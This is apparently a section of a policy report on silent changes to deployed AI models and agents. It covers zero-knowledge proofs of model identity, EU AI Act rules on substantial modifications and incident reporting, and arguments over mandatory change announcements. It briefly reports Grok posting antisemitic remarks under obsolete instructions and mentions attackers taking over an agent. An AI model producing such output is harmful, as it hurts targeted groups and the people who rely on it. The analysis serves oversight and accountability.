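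Cryptography can provide similar evidence without special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. According to Chauvin and colleagues, one such system takes several minutes to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. Generating proofs for an agent's task with 20 model calls could therefore take an hour or more. A newer method, TOPLOC, requires much less computation but still needs the provider's cooperation.

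The provider could instead prove only a random sample of its answers. If it secretly uses another model for 1% of requests, proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers would expose it 95% of the time. This works only if the provider commits to each answer before it learns which ones the auditor will pick.

None of these proofs covers the whole agent. In July 2025, xAI could have proved that Grok was running the correct model even while obsolete instructions made it post antisemitic remarks. The memory bug in Claude Code was also outside the model. A deployer could put its prompt and software inside the secure area too, but the agent would still depend on websites, databases and other companies' tools, which can change without affecting the hash.

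Proof of identity can even discourage providers from improving safety, because fixing a known weakness changes the hash and invalidates the proof. An auditor should therefore treat a changed hash as a reason to test again, but should not treat an unchanged one as evidence of safety.

### Which changes count under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit rule on changes after an assessment. The rule applies to high-risk systems, including many used in employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. These must go through a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight.

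The Act uses some words differently from how software engineers often use them. If a vendor builds a hiring agent on another company's language model and sells the agent to a retailer, the vendor is the agent's "provider" and the retailer is its "deployer". The examples below use the terms vendor, retailer and model company for these three companies.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "substantial modification" as a change after launch that the initial assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, such a change requires a new assessment, even if the system stays with the same customer. Changes that result from a system's continued learning are exempt if the vendor planned and documented them in advance.

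The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* is slightly broader. It calls for a new assessment for any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. The difference matters for silent changes because a vendor that learns of a new model usually knows that it *may* affect compliance, but needs to run tests to find out whether it does.

In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this. CERRE suggests they should cover changes to the model, tools, data sources and safety filters, as well as system prompts that unlock new abilities. The table applies the Act's definition to the hiring agent, but regulators could decide some of these cases differently.

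| Silent change | Would it require a new assessment? | Who would be responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| The model company replaces the model | Yes, if it affects compliance and the vendor's assessment did not foresee it | Probably the vendor |
| The vendor rewrites the prompt or adds a tool | Yes, on the same conditions | The vendor |
| The retailer lowers the score that applicants need | Unclear, because the software itself is unchanged | The retailer, if the change counts |
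| The retailer starts using the agent to decide on promotions | Probably, because the intended purpose has changed | The retailer |
| The agent learns from its work | No, if the vendor planned and assessed that learning | Nobody |

The case in the first row is the hardest. CERRE explains that an outside party that makes a substantial modification becomes the system's new provider. Taken literally, this rule could make a model company legally responsible for a hiring agent it doesn't know about, just because it updated its own model. A regulator would more likely hold the vendor responsible, but the vendor can't start a new assessment until it finds out about the change. Vendors of high-risk systems therefore have a strong reason to monitor endpoints and to demand contracts that require notice of changes.

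During a staged rollout, an audited version and an unaudited one can run at the same time. The Act exempts research and testing before launch, but not tests in real-world conditions. Separate rules allow such tests for high-risk systems. CERRE found no equivalent rules for general-purpose models and wants clearer guidance on when a test counts as a launch.

Most agents fall outside these rules. An agent that issues refunds or writes code is usually not high-risk, so there is no initial assessment to compare a later version with. But if a company uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE thinks the position is much less clear if staff only use a general assistant to summarise applicants' CVs. It is also unclear who is responsible if an agent takes on a high-risk task without being told to.

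Model companies have a weaker duty that does not depend on high-risk use. They must give companies that build on their models up-to-date information about the models' abilities and limitations (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duty is subject to trade-secret protection, and many open-source models are exempt. A major update would probably make the old information wrong, so the company would have to revise it. But the duty doesn't require advance notice of each change, and a brief routing error probably wouldn't affect the documentation.

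Many of these rules are not yet in force. The Act took effect on 1 August 2024, but an amendment postponed its high-risk requirements. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* dates the amendment to 27 July 2026. The requirements will apply to uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Pustozerova and colleagues.

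### Reporting serious incidents

The AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A silent change that causes none of these does not have to be reported, however large it is. Pustozerova and colleagues stress that the same is true of a security breach, so an attacker could take control of a high-risk agent without the company having to report it, as long as no such harm followed.

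The provider of a high-risk system must report serious harm as soon as it has established that the system probably caused it. The final deadline is 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. Some incidents have a limit of two days, according to Blue Note Logic's *Reporting of serious incidents*. The provider does not have to link the incident to a particular update, which can take months.

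If the retailer discovers the harm but can't reach the vendor, it has to report the incident itself. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* says that a vendor counts as unreachable after 24 hours without replying. Authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report.

Model companies have a separate reporting duty if their models pose "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. They report to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. This duty could cover an incident with an agent that is not high-risk, but it too begins when harm occurs, not when the agent changes.

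The deadlines also run only from the day a company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI's security team took up to 54 days to document the Australian Medicare breach, and under a 15-day limit that time might not have counted. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency, which would have missed the deadline by two weeks or more. (EU law does not cover a breach in Australia, so this is only a comparison.)

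*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. An open letter that Uuk summarises warns that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results and other claims independently. Without that ability, a regulator could receive a truthful report on one configuration and be unable to tell that the company was already serving another.

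### Should providers have to announce every change?

A law could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring providers to announce every change to a model or the software that serves it. Chauvin and colleagues think providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whatever its cause, because such changes can break customers' software and spoil research. They asked four providers about suspected changes and none would explain them, which suggests that voluntary disclosure is not enough.

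Providers have several reasonable objections to announcing changes, including security. If a provider announces that it has fixed a particular jailbreak, attackers learn what to try on systems that do not have the fix yet. But the provider could announce at once that something has changed and give the details later, because a deployer mainly needs to know that it should rerun its tests.

Companies also have good reason to withhold trade secrets, since a description of new serving software could help a competitor. Pustozerova and colleagues point out a similar danger with incident reports, that an attacker might cause an incident just to make a company reveal confidential information. But a new version number reveals very little, as does a fingerprint like the one OpenAI used to return with its models' replies.

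A stronger objection to written notices is that there would be too many of them. A large provider may change some part of its system every day. Few customers would read hundreds of announcements a year, and the important ones would be easy to miss. But software can read a fingerprint in every reply and group the results by version. If customers get different versions on the same day, the fingerprints would also show who got which, while a public announcement might not.

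A duty to announce changes could have unwanted effects. Providers might combine many small updates into a few large ones, making the cause of a failure harder to find. They might also delay a useful fix if every announcement led customers to repeat expensive tests. And an honest provider, like the deployer that logged its prompt edit, could attract more blame than one that kept quiet.

Aviation offers a partial answer to that last problem. Pustozerova and colleagues describe EU rules that require airlines and others to report safety incidents. The rules also remove identifying details and protect the people who report. A similar scheme for AI could protect a provider from punishment for promptly disclosing a change, but leave it responsible for any harm the change caused.

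The case for a fingerprint in every reply is strong, because it would take providers little effort and give deployers most of what they need. The case for publishing a full description of every change is much weaker. Neither would necessarily help with changes the provider has not noticed. Anthropic could not have announced its routing error when it began in August 2025, because the company did not yet know about it. A fingerprint would have revealed the error only if it had recorded which servers handled each request, not just which model the company meant to serve.
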